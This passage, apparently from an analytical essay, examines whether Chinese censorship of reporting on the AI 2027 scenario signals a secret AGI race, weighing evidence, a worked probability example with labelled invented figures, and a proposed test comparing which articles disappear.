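So far the signs are inconsistent. Foreign warnings were still reaching Chinese readers in 2026, when Fudan scholars discussed an American scenario of economic collapse and *Global Times* reported Anthropic researchers' fears. Chinese experts still disagreed in public about whether to slow down. Official messages about China's ambitions were plentiful, but they had been since 2017, so this third sign is nearly useless. *Qiushi* also warned of an intelligence explosion, and official worry about losing control of AI seems to have led to more writing on the subject.

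The proposal can still partly work. Leaders might talk openly about a danger that threatens everyone while hiding a race to build AGI first, and a fall in writing about the race would then be informative. But editors had other reasons to avoid that part of *AI 2027*. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large news site would cut China from such an article 80 percent of the time if Beijing were secretly racing and 70 percent of the time if it weren't. The second figure is high because stories about the General Secretary are always risky. An analyst who initially thought a race as likely as not would raise the estimate from 50 to about 53 percent after seeing the cut article.

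The researchers also gave a rival explanation, that censors care most about whether a text could bring large numbers of people together to act. This fits the fact that people in China could still read the scenario's website without a VPN (software for getting round the state's blocks), even though the scenario describes a coup and a democratic revolution. The scenario is long and in English, and most Chinese posts about it had very few readers. On this view, censors would let an economist predict that AI will destroy millions of jobs, but would quickly remove a post asking taxi drivers to gather outside a robotaxi company.

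The researchers suggest that the missing entries on Sina Finance reflect self-censorship by writers who didn't want to lose their accounts. Potential for mobilisation doesn't explain these gaps, since a fictional theft of model weights wouldn't have led to protests. The two explanations complement each other, because censors who seldom say where the limit is can leave much of the cutting to nervous writers.

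Readers of the study offered more mundane explanations for why the website wasn't blocked. One pointed out that China's firewall blocks sites on a list and often takes months to add even popular ones. Another guessed that the censors hadn't seen the site yet. A third thought the censors might be able to distinguish predicting a disaster from wanting one. The first two explanations are hard to rule out, and if either is right, the site's availability is almost no evidence about policy.

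A better test would separate censorship of AGI from censorship of Chinese politics. Researchers could save copies of new articles every few minutes and see which ones disappear, comparing articles on AGI that don't mention China, articles on Chinese politics that don't mention AGI, and articles that cover both. In April 2025, Sina Finance's version kept the extinction forecast but left out the Chinese government, which points to ordinary caution about politics. If long, unexciting articles about AGI with no Chinese people or institutions in them began to disappear from The Paper within hours, that would be much stronger evidence that officials in Beijing had become less tolerant of writing about AGI.
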